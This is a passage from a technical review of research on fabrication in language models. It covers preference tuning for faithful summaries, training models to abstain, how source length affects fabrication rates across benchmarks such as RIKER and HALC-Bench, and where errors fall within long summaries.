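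The mix of injected errors seemed to affect faithfulness. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.73 without injected errors and 0.71 after DPO with false entities alone. Adding lightly paraphrased errors raised the score to 0.77, while adding heavily paraphrased ones instead gave 0.71 and adding both gave 0.74. Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO is sensitive to data quality. That is plausible, but the best score had a standard deviation of 0.04, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

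They also tried pairing each preferred summary with three rejected ones, but this did not beat ordinary DPO at any model size they tested. The extra summaries included more heavily paraphrased ones, so the problem may have been their quality rather than their number.

The main experiment compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on the reference summaries but not the wrong ones. The scores are again shares of supported claims, and the last two columns show how much of the remaining unfaithfulness each method removed.

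| Qwen2.5 model | Untuned | SFT | DPO | Removed by SFT | Removed by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 4% | 18% |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 16% | 26% |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 22% | 22% |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 20% | 20% |

Lakara and colleagues argue that DPO has diminishing returns as models grow. The gain shrinks from 5 points for the two smallest models to 1 point for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. Much of this decline occurs because the largest model had only 5 points left to gain. DPO removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the remaining unfaithfulness at every size. The estimate for the largest model is very rough, since its rounded scores are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about a third.

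DPO's advantage over SFT fits the claim better. It falls from 4 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2 at 1.5 billion, then disappears. However, it may have been noise even in the small models. The paper's appendix gives slightly different scores for the smallest model: 0.74 untuned, 0.75 after SFT and 0.77 after DPO. On those figures, DPO leads by 2 points at both of the smaller sizes, which is no more than the standard deviation of its scores. It also removes only 12% of the smallest model's unfaithfulness. This experiment gives little reason to prefer DPO to SFT at any size.

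The results suggest that DPO is a weak substitute for size among very small models. Each model with DPO was still less faithful than the next larger one without it. For someone who could run either, the 3-billion-parameter model as released (0.91) is a better choice than the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO (0.86).

### SummLlama3

DPO has been used on small models since at least 2023, when Intel released Neural Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned with it. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make a small model compete with a much larger one at summarising, in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. Their preference pairs contained summaries that models had written, with no errors planted in them.

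Thirteen models summarised 14,000 documents, including news articles, medical papers and meeting transcripts. A language model scored the summaries, and the researchers paired a high-scoring summary with a clearly lower-scoring one of the same document. They compared four scoring methods, the simplest of which was a single overall mark from 1 to 5. The most detailed method checked which sentences were faithful and which key facts the summary covered, then averaged percentages for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. They trained each version of Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs.

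The table gives the average share of faithful sentences, as judged by a language model and by people.

| Model | How the pairs were scored | Automatic | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | untuned | 0.864 | 0.902 |
| Llama 3 8B | one mark from Llama 3 8B | 0.836 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3 8B | one mark from Llama 3 70B | 0.878 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3 8B | three marks from Llama 3 70B | 0.889 | 0.925 |
| Llama 3 8B | detailed percentages from Llama 3 70B | 0.931 | 0.980 |
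| Llama 3 70B | untuned | 0.931 | 0.953 |
| Llama 3 70B | detailed percentages from Llama 3 70B | 0.950 | not tested |

SummLlama3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on detailed scores, matched the untuned 70-billion-parameter model in faithfulness in the automatic test and beat it by 2.7 points in the human one. That lead is tentative because people judged only 70 summaries from each model. They also rated SummLlama3-8B's summaries as more complete (0.697 against 0.659) and much more concise (0.959 against 0.792). Training on the weaker judge's scores, however, made the model less faithful.

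When both models had the same tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model was still more faithful than the smaller one, but the gap shrank from 6.7 points to 1.9. DPO removed about half of the smaller model's unfaithfulness and 28% of the larger one's. This is better evidence of diminishing returns than Lakara and colleagues' results, though the larger model may have gained less because it was trained on its own scores.

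Song and colleagues also showed directly how the choice of pairs matters. They kept the model, the training method and the collection of summaries the same, but chose the pairs by one quality at a time:

| Pairs chosen for | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
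| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |

Choosing pairs for completeness made the model slightly less faithful.

Good feedback doesn't always make a model more faithful. Two other preference methods, PPO and KTO, used the same detailed scores but left the model less faithful than before training, with faithfulness at 0.842 and 0.809 respectively. PPO needed a separate reward model, and Song and colleagues suspect it scored the summaries inaccurately.

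DPO also did better than SFT here. Imitating human-written summaries lowered faithfulness to 0.774, while imitating the most faithful model-written ones raised it to 0.903, still below DPO's 0.931. Imitating the most faithful summaries also made the model copy more, lowering its score for new wording from 0.696 to 0.559. DPO left that score almost unchanged at 0.691, so copying can't explain its gain in faithfulness. In Lakara and colleagues' experiment, DPO's advantage over SFT had disappeared by 3 billion parameters, but these results show that this doesn't always happen.

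### Preferences from several imperfect detectors

Labelling the pairs without a large judge takes less compute. Model-based preference optimisation, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2024, always labels a summary from beam search as the preferred one. Beam search keeps several partial summaries at each step and ends with the one to which the model gives the highest overall probability. These summaries are more faithful on average, but the rule mislabels every pair in which the other summary is better. When Ye and colleagues retested the method, Llama 3.2 3B's AlignScore on Reddit posts fell from 91.4 to 86.4. However, they used pairs of similar summaries, on which the method was known to work badly.

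Ye and colleagues' own method scores both summaries with two detectors that need little compute, one based on sentence similarity and one on entailment. It keeps a pair only if both detectors give the same summary the higher score. Suppose each detector identifies the more faithful summary 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both would be right for 64% of pairs and wrong for 4%, so the filter would keep 68% of pairs and label 94% of those correctly. It would discard the other 32%, which is within the 27% to 37% range they observed. Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, so the true share of correct labels is probably lower.

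They then trained four models with DPO. The table gives AlignScores before and after.

| Model | News articles | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4B | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 |

After tuning, BART, by far the smallest model, scored slightly higher than the untuned Llama on news and higher than all the other tuned models on Reddit posts. BART may have started with a low score on news partly because it was trained to reproduce reference summaries that contained unsupported details, a problem Maynez and colleagues had found in human-written summaries. If so, part of its large gain came from undoing the effects of that earlier training.

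The filter helped less consistently, raising the AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowering it in 5. Similarity between the two summaries mattered more for BART, at least on news articles. BART reached 86.6 when the pairs were the two best results from beam search, which were nearly identical, but only 72.0 when one summary was a random sample. This would be expected from the loss, since the training signal is more specific to the words that differ when there are only a few of them.

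AlignScore wasn't used to label the pairs, but it relies on entailment, as the detectors used for labelling do. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models learning to score well on entailment-based detectors. Ye and colleagues also found that their tuned models left out more details, which reduces the risk of error but may make a summary less useful.

### Learning to decline

Preference pairs can also teach a model when not to answer. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) used 1,918 questions about Australian law to train Llama 3.2 1B. They made two pairs from each question. In one, the prompt contained the right legal text, and the correct answer was preferred over a fixed sentence saying that the context was insufficient. In the other, the prompt contained text from an unrelated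 document, and the preference was reversed.

In a test on 150 new questions, needless refusals fell from 53.2% to 1.5%. Correct refusals rose from 87.3% to 99.3%, so the fabrication rate fell from 12.7% to 0.7%. The model had clearly become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not just more or less cautious. But text from an unrelated document is easy to recognise as irrelevant. A harder test would use related text that lacks the answer, such as a question about pet deposits and a lease that only covers deposits in general.

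Results on harder questions are much less encouraging. Thakur and colleagues tested two models tuned with Trust-Align, a method from *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024) that uses preference optimisation to train models to answer only from retrieved documents. On unanswerable questions about *Minecraft*, the 3-billion-parameter model responded that it lacked the answer 89.3% of the time, up from 35.7% before tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 57.0% to 89.7%, so tuning almost erased the difference between the sizes. However, both tuned models attempted fewer than 44% of the answerable questions. Their accuracy on the questions they attempted barely changed, so tuning had mainly made them less likely to answer.

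Unlike the test Trust-Align was designed for, this one also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. This difference probably explains only a small part of the refusals, since the search had retrieved the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

Reinforcement learning caused a smaller drop in attempts at answerable questions in the same test. The 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1* declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Much of this came from its special prompt, since the untuned model with the same prompt declined 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. The training itself raised correct refusals by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points.

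### Do the gains carry over to long sources?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts. Ye and colleagues' sources average between 310 and 430 words, and Song and colleagues excluded documents longer than about 8,000 tokens. Nobody seems to have tuned a model for faithfulness on short sources and then measured unsupported details in its summaries of long ones.

Work on general long-context ability suggests that such gains may not carry over by themselves. *LongPO* (2025) trains models with preferences that link short and long inputs, and adds a constraint meant to preserve the model's existing ability on short ones. It beat SFT and plain DPO by 10 to more than 20 points on a range of long-context tasks. Plain DPO, which used the same preference data without the constraint, also made the model worse on short tasks. *SoLoPO* (2025) combines preference training on short inputs with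 a step that aligns the rewards for short and long ones, and reports better generalisation across lengths than ordinary preference methods.

Both papers measure task performance, which can improve without any change in the rate of unsupported details. Training on short sources might still reduce wrong names and numbers, because a model can avoid those errors by checking a single passage. It seems less likely to reduce mistakes about the order of events across a novel, since preference pairs built from a 400-word article contain few such mistakes.

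## How context length changes fabrication in question answering

RIKER, the test built from invented leases and reports, also has versions with sources of about 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Most open-weight models fabricated more often on these than on 32,000-token sources, and large models lost part of their lead over small ones. Some newer closed models instead decline more questions as the source grows, including ones the source answers.

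Roig ran 26 of the 35 models at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000. The lowest fabrication rate rose from 1.19% at 32,000 tokens to 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. This rise exaggerates the effect of length, because GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths, cannot accept 200,000 tokens. Of the seven models with rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens, only GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next were tested at 200,000. Among the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the lowest rate rose from 7.04% to 7.99% and then 10.25%.

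Changes within each model are a better guide to the effect of context length. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 models and fell for 7, with a median rise of about 4 percentage points. From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, it rose for all 11 models measured at both lengths, with a median rise of about 10 points.

Many of these changes could be due to chance. The published rates are consistent only with 126 probes at the shortest length, 180 at the middle length and 233 at the longest. For a model that fabricates about a quarter of the time, the change from the shortest length to either of the others is uncertain by nearly 10 points either way. All the models also answered the same questions, so a slightly harder set at one length would raise nearly every rate there. But five of the rises at 200,000 tokens exceed 13 points, which is more than chance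 would usually produce.

### Large models lose part of their lead

The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate at each context length and its best overall accuracy at the longest one. It leaves out a second, lower-precision copy of Qwen3 235B.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K | Overall accuracy, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% | 51.53% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (2507) | 36.11% | 35.07% | 41.04% | 65.45% |
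| Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B | 40.18% | 43.82% | 47.21% | 56.40% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% | 82.68% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% | 69.93% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 12.20% | 16.88% | 27.52% | 71.67% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44% | 52.22% | 52.09% | 46.13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% | 61.56% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% | 37.65% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% | 57.11% |

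At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fabricated about half as often as Qwen3 4B. At 200,000 tokens, the two were about equal, and Qwen3 235B fabricated slightly more often than Qwen3 4B. The larger model's lead also narrowed in other pairs from the same developer. The next table gives each lead in percentage points.

| Larger model, smaller model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 480B, Qwen3 Coder 30B | 28.0 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
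| Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout | 16.4 | 13.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3 30B | 16.3 | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3 4B | 5.5 | 7.7 | −7.1 |

The reversal in the last row is doubtful. In the first RIKER paper, Roig measured fabrication rates of 24.5% for Qwen3 235B and 33.0% for Qwen3 4B at 200,000 tokens, so the larger model still did better by 8.5 points. Those rates are consistent with only about 55 probes, and either gap could be due to chance. There is more support for the narrowing of the larger model's lead. In the first paper, the lead also shrank between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens in three of the four pairs, all except the two Llama 4 models.

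The 4-billion-parameter model is still not a good choice for long sources. Larger models were better at finding facts in them, even where size no longer helped models detect that a fact was missing. The 4-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy fell by 28 points between the shortest and longest tests, compared with 20 for Qwen3 235B. In the first paper, the smaller model answered 54% of the single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens, compared with 84% for the larger model.

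Qwen3 Next and Qwen3 30B-A3B lost the least accuracy. Both are mixture-of-experts models with few active parameters, and Roig suggests that this design may help with long sources. But Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B also has 3 billion active parameters, and it lost 21 points, compared with 13 for its general-purpose counterpart, so training seems a more likely explanation.

An older study, *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found that size helps with accuracy on long inputs. It compared Yi models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, all trained on the same mix of data and up to the same length of 200,000 tokens. The 34-billion model scored much higher than the 6-billion one at 4,000 tokens, and its score also fell less as the input grew. The comparison isolates size unusually well, but it provides little evidence about fabrication, because the tasks all had answers and the researchers began each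 reply for the model to stop it from refusing.

Even accuracy did not always improve with size. In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B at 4,000 tokens (96.5% against 95.5%) but much lower at 128,000 (66.6% against 77.0%). RIKER's results are similar. The larger model's overall accuracy fell by 28 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, while the smaller model's fell by 10.

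### GLM 4.6 near the limit of its window

GLM 4.6 fabricated on 7% of the probes at 32,000 tokens and 70% at 200,000. The first paper reported a similar rise, to 79%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to one particular set of questions.

GLM 4.6 and 4.7, the two models whose fabrication rates rose most, have context windows of 200,000 tokens according to their developer, Z.ai, so the longest test nearly fills them. The other nine models have windows of at least 256,000 tokens, by their developers' figures. A model may accept an input close to its limit without being able to use it well. But a larger window does not guarantee a good result. Meta lists a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which fabricated on more than half of the probes at both 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

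At a context length of 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 sometimes repeated itself until it reached the output limit and the test software cut the reply off. To check whether this explained the collapse, Roig raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1. The number of these runaway replies fell from 184 to 4, but overall accuracy also fell, from 37% to 27%, so the collapse must have another cause.

### When a weak model's rate falls

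A few weak models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 39.98% to 32.15%, and Llama 3.2 1B's fell from 47.35% to 28.33%.

A model's fabrication rate can fall without its judgement improving. A model that loses track of a long source may reply "Unknown" more often, even to questions the source answers, which would lower both its fabrication rate and its grounding accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy did fall, from 54% to 44%. Llama 3.2 1B could find few facts even at 32,000 tokens, so its fabrication rate means little at any length.

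The fall for Llama 3.1 8B may not be real. In the first paper, the model's rate rose from 62.5% to 71.3% between the same two lengths, though on far fewer probes.

Runaway replies could plausibly explain the lost accuracy but not the lower fabrication rate. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran on to the limit in 14% of its replies at a temperature of 0, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1. At 0, a model keeps repeating a phrase once repetition has become the most likely continuation. But a cut-off reply to a probe, like a garbled one, would presumably count as a fabrication and raise the rate. Runaway replies were also rare on probes. In the first paper, most came from questions that required adding up or comparing facts across documents, and for most models fewer than 0.5% of replies to other questions ran on to the limit.

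### Closed models in 2026

RIKER's long tests covered only open-weight models from 2025 and earlier. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026), from the consultancy AIMultiple, tested newer, mostly closed models on much longer inputs. It uses transcripts of company earnings calls published after the models' training data ended. The model receives one target transcript among many others, and a claim about a figure that the target never mentions. One of the 204 claims gives DocuSign's carbon emissions for a quarter in which the company's call did not discuss emissions. The only correct answer to each claim is that the target transcript doesn't mention the figure.

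| Model | Input tested (tokens) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, searching a file | 850,000 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 150,000 | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1,000,000 | 92.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 200,000 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 67.2% |
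| GPT-5.4 mini | 250,000 | 33.3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well with a million tokens of input, so a long input doesn't have to cause frequent fabrication. Claude Fable 5 searched the transcripts with software tools instead of reading them all in its context window, so its perfect score is not comparable with the others.

For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the presumably larger model did better. But the two models in each pair also come from different versions, and GPT-5.4 mini was given a quarter as much text as GPT-5.5. Dilmegani tested each model at only one length, so the results can't show whether length raised any model's error rate.

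The scoring may also overstate fabrication. A model that rejects a claim as false gets no credit, because that answer is taken to imply that the transcript gives a different figure. But a model might answer "no" just because nothing in the transcript supports the claim.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, varied the source length and got a very different result, with no fabrications in 5,760 replies to questions about facts that the source never stated. A program generated 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, each with a fixed list of attributes, and described them in sources of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at every length, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models up to 128,000 tokens.

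That is weaker evidence than it seems, because each length had only 20 such questions, asked three times in each of four text formats. With 20 questions, a true fabrication rate of 10% would still produce no fabrications about one time in eight.

The models also became more willing to decline in general. Eliav gave them false statements about facts the source did contain, such as a wrong diameter for a star, and asked whether the statements were right. The table shows how often each model declined to answer.

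| Model | 2K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 13% | 36% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 9% | 15% | not tested | not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5's zero fabrication rate at 128,000 tokens is not very impressive, because it also declined to judge 90% of the statements it could have checked. Gemini 3.5 Flash also made nothing up, and its result is more impressive because it declined far less often, although in HALC-Bench it got a third of the claims wrong.

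Much of this difference probably comes from the probes. If every guild in Eliav's source has the same attributes, a fact missing for one guild is presumably missing for all of them, so no neighbouring entry contains a plausible wrong answer. In HALC-Bench, other companies' transcripts often discuss the missing figure, and in RIKER, other leases may contain the missing clause. Lewis found that Qwen models of similar size did fabricate in RIKER with thinking off, which is the setting Eliav used.

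In an academic study, *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) found an effect of length between these extremes. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and varied the input from a tenth of each model's context window to all of it. The table gives their faithfulness score, where 100% means no fabrications.

| Model | Full window (tokens) | Average over all lengths | At the full window |
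|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 83.2% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 86.7% | 84.0% |

The average includes results at the full window, so the drop from short inputs may be somewhat larger than the table shows. But filling the window had little effect on three of the four models, and none of the four declined nearly as much as GLM 4.6 did.

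Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also told the models not to make anything up. When the input filled GPT-5 mini's context window, this instruction raised its faithfulness from 73% to 90% but lowered the share of stated facts it found from 89% to 72%. The model declined to answer more often, including on many questions it would otherwise have got right. The instruction barely changed the results for Gemini or Claude.

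### Why a longer source might cause fabrication

One likely cause is that longer sources contain more passages resembling the answer, such as pet deposits in other leases when the lease in question has none. In the first RIKER paper, the sources contained 10 leases at the shortest length, 37 at the middle length and 60 at the longest. If each of the other leases independently had a 1% chance of misleading the model, the chance of at least one misleading it would rise from 9% with 10 leases to 45% with 60. Most models' fabrication rates rose much less than this, so this simple calculation evidently doesn't describe how the risk grows.

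*ClinTraceBench* (2026) provides good evidence for this cause. It asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's hospital record does not state. The table shows how often the models answered anyway.

| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64.5% | 11.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.5% | 10.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 0.6% | 9.3% |
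| Claude Sonnet | 79.6% | 7.4% | 25.3% |

Adding the earlier visits more than doubled every model's fabrication rate. The questions stayed the same, so harder questions can't explain the rise. But the earlier visits added both length and related medical facts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Distracting text can also mislead models when the source is short. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models read a passage containing a planted wrong answer. When they answered instead of declining, they gave the planted answer 60% of the time. Such a passage is more misleading than a neighbouring lease because it appears to answer the question itself. Hsieh and colleagues tested less misleading distractors in longer texts. They hid a number under a keyword and filled the rest of the text with other keywords and numbers. At 256,000 tokens,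 Yi 34B's score dropped by about 40 points, and it often returned a number located near the right one in the text.

A second possible cause is that the model's attention is spread over more tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. It gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token has a score of s and n others have a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is

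eˢ / (eˢ + n).

If the relevant token's score s is 10, it receives 41% of the attention weight among 32,000 other tokens and 10% among 200,000. It would need a higher score to keep its 41% share in the longer context. Real models have many attention heads and can learn sharper scores, so this example shows only how dilution could happen.

The best evidence for dilution comes from Du and colleagues, who found that accuracy falls even when the padding is blank space, which contains nothing distracting. However, they measured correct answers to exam problems, not fabrication. The number of tokens also doesn't fully explain how much a model recalls. Eliav wrote the same facts in four formats, and at the 128,000-token step Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of them from plain text but 82% to 87% from the other three, even though the plain text was the shortest version, at about 94,000 tokens.

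Models may also have had too little training on very long inputs. Alibaba, for example, pretrained the original Qwen3 mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens and used 32,768-token sequences only in a final, much shorter stage. A model trained this way has had little training in connecting a question to text 200,000 tokens earlier. GLM 4.6's collapse near its context limit is consistent with this explanation.

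Hsieh and colleagues tested the idea more directly on a series of 7-billion-parameter models trained on inputs of different lengths. Models trained on longer inputs generally scored higher, and scores dropped abruptly when an input was longer than any in training. But the model trained on up to a million tokens did worse on 256,000-token inputs than the one trained on up to 512,000. Because these tests measured accuracy, they are better evidence that the idea explains lost facts than that it explains invented ones.

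The last explanation is that models are bad at establishing that something is absent. A model can answer a question by finding one passage, but to decline correctly it has to rule out every passage, and a longer source has more of them. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. With inputs of only about 5,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average F1 score of 67%, and GPT-4.1 mini had 36%. When the researchers instead inserted lines into poems, both models found nearly all the inserted lines.

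Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss gaps because attention has nothing there to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised Claude's score to 83% and GPT-4.1 mini's to 52%. This fits their explanation, but the scores would probably have risen even if it were wrong, because a marked gap is easier to find. Longer poems were clearly harder than short ones, while length mattered much less for lists of numbers and computer code.

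A model that can't establish whether a long source lacks some information may either guess or decline to answer. On long sources, GLM 4.6 mostly answered questions that had no answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly declined to judge statements that it could have checked. Eliav suspects that training that penalises confident mistakes has pushed current models towards declining. Checking this would require testing a model on the same long sources before and after that training.

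## Source length, summary length and position in long summaries

When a long document gets a bad summary, the document's length may not be the cause. Long documents usually get longer summaries, which have room for more errors, and errors are more common in some parts of a summary than in others. Studies that set out to vary source length, summary length or position in the summary often vary another of the three as well. In experiments that separate them, source length alone has had little consistent effect on summaries of documents up to about 8,000 tokens, but the end of the summary is less faithful than the rest in most models tested. Almost none of this work compares model sizes.

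### The end of the summary

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise Wikipedia texts. The paper mentions sources of up to 16,000 tokens, but its tables cover 1,000 to 8,000. Each model wrote short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the source's length. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to split every summary sentence into claims. They then scored each claim against each part of the source with Vectara's open HHEM classifier and kept the claim's highest score.

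The researchers cut each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each part. With f₁ to f₅ as the five averages, their sensitivity measure is

(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)/4 − f₅,

expressed in percentage points. For Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token sources, the five scores were 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67. The first four average 0.76, so the sensitivity is 9 points. A positive value means that the last part is less faithful than the rest.

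The next table shows the published scores averaged over all eight source lengths. The paper's main text lists the same scores for Llama that its appendix lists for GPT-4o mini, so the Llama rows use the appendix's separate Llama scores.

| Model | Summaries | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last fifth | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | short | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 6.6 |
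| Llama 3.1 8B | long | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | short | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | long | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | short | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | long | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | short | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | long | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 |

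Yang and colleagues conclude that the drop in faithfulness at the end of a summary gets worse in longer summaries. Their sensitivity scores support this for Llama and Qwen but not for the other two models. GPT-4o mini's long summaries were less faithful throughout than its short ones, but dropped slightly less at the end. Mistral's short summaries had a drop, but its long ones had almost none.

The long summaries were also shorter than intended. For 7,000-token sources, the prompt specified 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the four models' average lengths ranged from 751 to 925 words. Models often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs when prompted for longer summaries, and the researchers excluded those outputs.

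Source length made little difference to overall faithfulness. Llama's short summaries averaged 0.73 across the five parts for both 1,000-token and 8,000-token sources, while its long summaries averaged 0.71 at 1,000 tokens and 0.74 at 8,000. Claims could match more passages by accident in a longer source, which could hide a real decline. But GPT-4's sentence-by-sentence ratings of Llama's long summaries also showed no decline, with faithfulness at 83.3% for 1,000-token sources and 86.8% for 8,000-token sources.

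The drop at the end may still depend on source length. For Llama's short summaries, the average sensitivity was 4.7 points for sources of up to 4,000 tokens and 8.4 for longer ones. The drop also occurs outside Wikipedia. Llama's long summaries had average sensitivities of 5.4 to 8.2 points on two collections of scientific papers and one of government reports.

#### Possible causes

Summaries may naturally put the best-supported facts first. To test this, the researchers scored human-written summaries of news articles. Their scores dipped in the middle of the summary and then recovered, while the scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 0.6 at the end.

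They instead attribute the drop to attention. As a summary grows, the model can attend more to what it has already written and less to the source. In Llama, the attention weights for the final sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, the weights were similar for all three, which fits the lack of a drop in its long summaries.

This is a correlation in two models, so it is weak evidence of a cause. Concluding sentences could also produce a drop, because the scoring method checks for a single supporting passage, and a sentence that draws a general lesson from a whole article may not have one. Distinguishing endings that generalise from endings that misstate a fact would require human labels.

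#### Remedies

Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token sources:

- Chunking summarises the source in pieces of 2,048 tokens and then merges the results.
- MInference processes the source with sparse attention, which skips some of the connections between tokens.
- LongWriter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to write long outputs.
- AdaCAD changes how the model picks each token, to give the source more influence.

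| Method | Average of all five parts | Last fifth | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Chunking | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.75 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.75 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.77 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Chunking nearly removed the drop. AdaCAD had the worst sensitivity but matched chunking in overall faithfulness, because it improved every part except the last. Sensitivity therefore measures how errors are distributed, and average faithfulness is more useful for finding the model with the fewest errors.

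### The position of the evidence in the source

An error near the end of a summary may concern any part of the source. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of a source are summarised less faithfully by models. It uses six collections, most with five documents or sections per source. The detector MiniCheck scored each summary sentence against every document separately, and the researchers then assigned the sentence to the highest-scoring document. This separates faithfulness from coverage, so that a sentence about the second document doesn't count as an error just because the fourth doesn't support it.

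On four of the six collections, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. But the middle of a scientific paper may simply be harder to summarise than its introduction, so the researchers reordered the documents and had GPT-4o summarise them again. The table gives the faithfulness scores for each placement of the most relevant documents.

| Collection | Average source length (words) | Original order | First | Middle | Last |
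|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience (abstracts) | 805 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| PubMed (papers) | 2,850 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 4,926 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
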